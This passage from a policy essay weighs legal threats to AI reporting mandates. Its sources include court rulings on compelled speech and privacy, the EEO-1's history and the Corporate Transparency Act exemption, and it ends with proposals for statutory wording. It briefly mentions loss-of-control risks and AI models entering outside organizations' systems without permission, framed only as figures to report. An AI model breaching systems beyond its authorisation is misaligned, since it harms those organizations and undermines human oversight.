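In the other case, New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly records on all their hosts in the city, including names, addresses and fees. In 2019 a federal judge blocked the law as a probable violation of the Fourth Amendment, because the city was demanding so many private records without suspecting particular hosts. A regulator that asked an AI developer how many tokens it had sold would be in a much stronger position than one that asked for every customer's name or conversations.

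### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Jack Brown of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, argued at the August hearing that the EEO-1 violates this principle by making employers declare the race of workers who would rather not state it. A broad version of his argument would also cast doubt on the government's power to require tax returns, but AI developers might succeed in challenging a reporting mandate with a narrower version.

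In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a California law probably violated the Constitution by requiring social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the reports made companies express opinions on controversial subjects in terms chosen by the state. California later agreed to stop enforcing that part of the law.

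Earlier that year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against another California law, which required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The state could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential, and the court still found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. Confidentiality therefore does not fully protect a reporting law from a First Amendment challenge, but it can help. When an investment manager objected in 2011 to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, an appeals court in Washington upheld the duty, noting that the agency was the only audience.

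AI developers have begun to make such claims. In December 2025, xAI sued over California's training-data law, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. That law requires developers to publish information about their training data, so the case would not settle whether a state can demand confidential figures.

These rulings favor requirements to report facts. A developer would have trouble arguing that the number of chips it owns is a controversial opinion. It would have a better argument against a form that required it to say whether its model spreads disinformation, or to predict how what the model tells users might harm them. California's summaries of catastrophic risk fall in between. They require judgment, but mostly about events such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not about which opinions people should hear. Both *Bonta* rulings came early in the litigation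 and from one appeals court, but that court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

### Cost and pressure on the numbers

The work of reporting is a weaker objection to AI reports than to the EEO-1. By the government's estimates, the abandoned 2024 survey of AI developers would have taken about a thousandth as many hours as the EEO-1. The government's own costs may be a greater threat to AI reports. An AI regulator would need engineers to read them, and an agency short of money may drop a report that no law requires. Congress could make this less tempting by charging large developers a fee that the regulator could spend only on collecting and checking their reports.

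The worry about pressure on the numbers applies more strongly to AI developers. Joseph Kohm of Do No Harm, a group that opposes racial preferences in medicine, told the August hearing, "What the government counts, institutions manage." An employer that hires by race to improve its EEO-1 figures breaks the law. A developer can lower its count of break-ins by preventing them, which is what the regulator wants, but it can do so more easily by searching fewer logs. The EEOC also fears that an employer with balanced figures will wrongly assume it has obeyed the law. A developer with no recorded incidents and its regulator could both become complacent in the same way.

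### Wording that binds the agency

Section 709(c) lets the EEOC choose which reports to require, so the agency can drop a reporting duty. But the section also orders the EEOC to make apprenticeship programs keep a list of applicants in the order they applied, and the agency cannot drop that requirement.

Under the 2026 proposal, the EEOC would abolish all the reports but keep the list of applicants, because Congress required the list and the EEOC has no power to abolish it. The EEOC would stop requiring programs to record the applicants' race and sex, because it had added that requirement on its own authority and Congress's wording did not protect it.

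Mandatory wording can also fail if the agency has broad power to grant exemptions. In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress required millions of companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them, to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. The Act also let the Treasury exempt types of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest. In March 2025 the department used that power to exempt every company formed in the United States.

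The table compares these duties with others that governments have ended or tried to end.

| Duty | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large AI training runs | Executive order of 2023 | President Trump revoked the order before quarterly filing began |
| EEO-1 reports from contractors with 50 to 99 workers | Executive order of 1965 | President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
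| Pay data on the EEO-1 | Paperwork clearance of up to three years | The EEOC collected two years of data, then dropped the requirement |
| EEO-1 head counts | Agency rule that the law allows but does not require | The EEOC collected them for almost 60 years, then proposed to stop |
| Company ownership reports | Statute with a broad power to exempt | The Treasury exempted all domestic companies in 2025 |
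| List of apprenticeship applicants | Statute that requires it | The EEOC proposed to keep only what the statute specifies |

The AI laws' weakness is nearly the opposite of the EEO-1's. California's legislature wrote the requirements for incident reports and summaries of internal risk into SB 53 itself, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot abolish them. But the law specifies so little about what the summaries must contain that a developer could comply for years without reporting any useful numbers. The FRONTIER Act would have the same problem.

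Congress could fix this by listing a few required figures in the law, such as total computing capacity, the shares used for training and internal work, and the number of outside organizations whose systems a model entered without permission. It should let the regulator add figures or replace one with a better measure of the same thing, but not drop one outright. The regulator could then update the form as AI changes without being able to remove everything from it. Any exemption should be temporary, apply to a single developer, and come with a public explanation that leaves out trade secrets.

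The law should also cover the case where the regulator refuses to collect the reports. It could require developers to use the previous form if the regulator does not issue a new one, and to send it to the department's inspector general if the usual website is closed. Writing the duty into the statute would also help if the form's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act expires. Courts have refused to let people use that Act as an excuse for not filing tax returns, because Congress itself requires the returns.

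Courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, but they are reluctant to supervise how well it does its job in general. A judge could therefore enforce a requirement to open the filing website by January 15 much more easily than a requirement to "monitor frontier AI". Someone would still have to sue, and a state that had opted to receive the reports under the FRONTIER Act would have a good reason to do so if they stopped.

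The EEO-1 lasted almost sixty years on permissive wording, so how long a reporting duty lasts also depends on who finds it useful. State agencies used the EEO-1 to investigate complaints, researchers used it to measure segregation, and employers compared themselves with the published totals for their industries. Some of the country's largest employers therefore opposed ending the form, even though they had to fill it out. AI developers would learn little from totals covering eight companies, but they might defend a reporting duty that brought them prompt warnings about problems such as the faulty cybersecurity tests of 2026.
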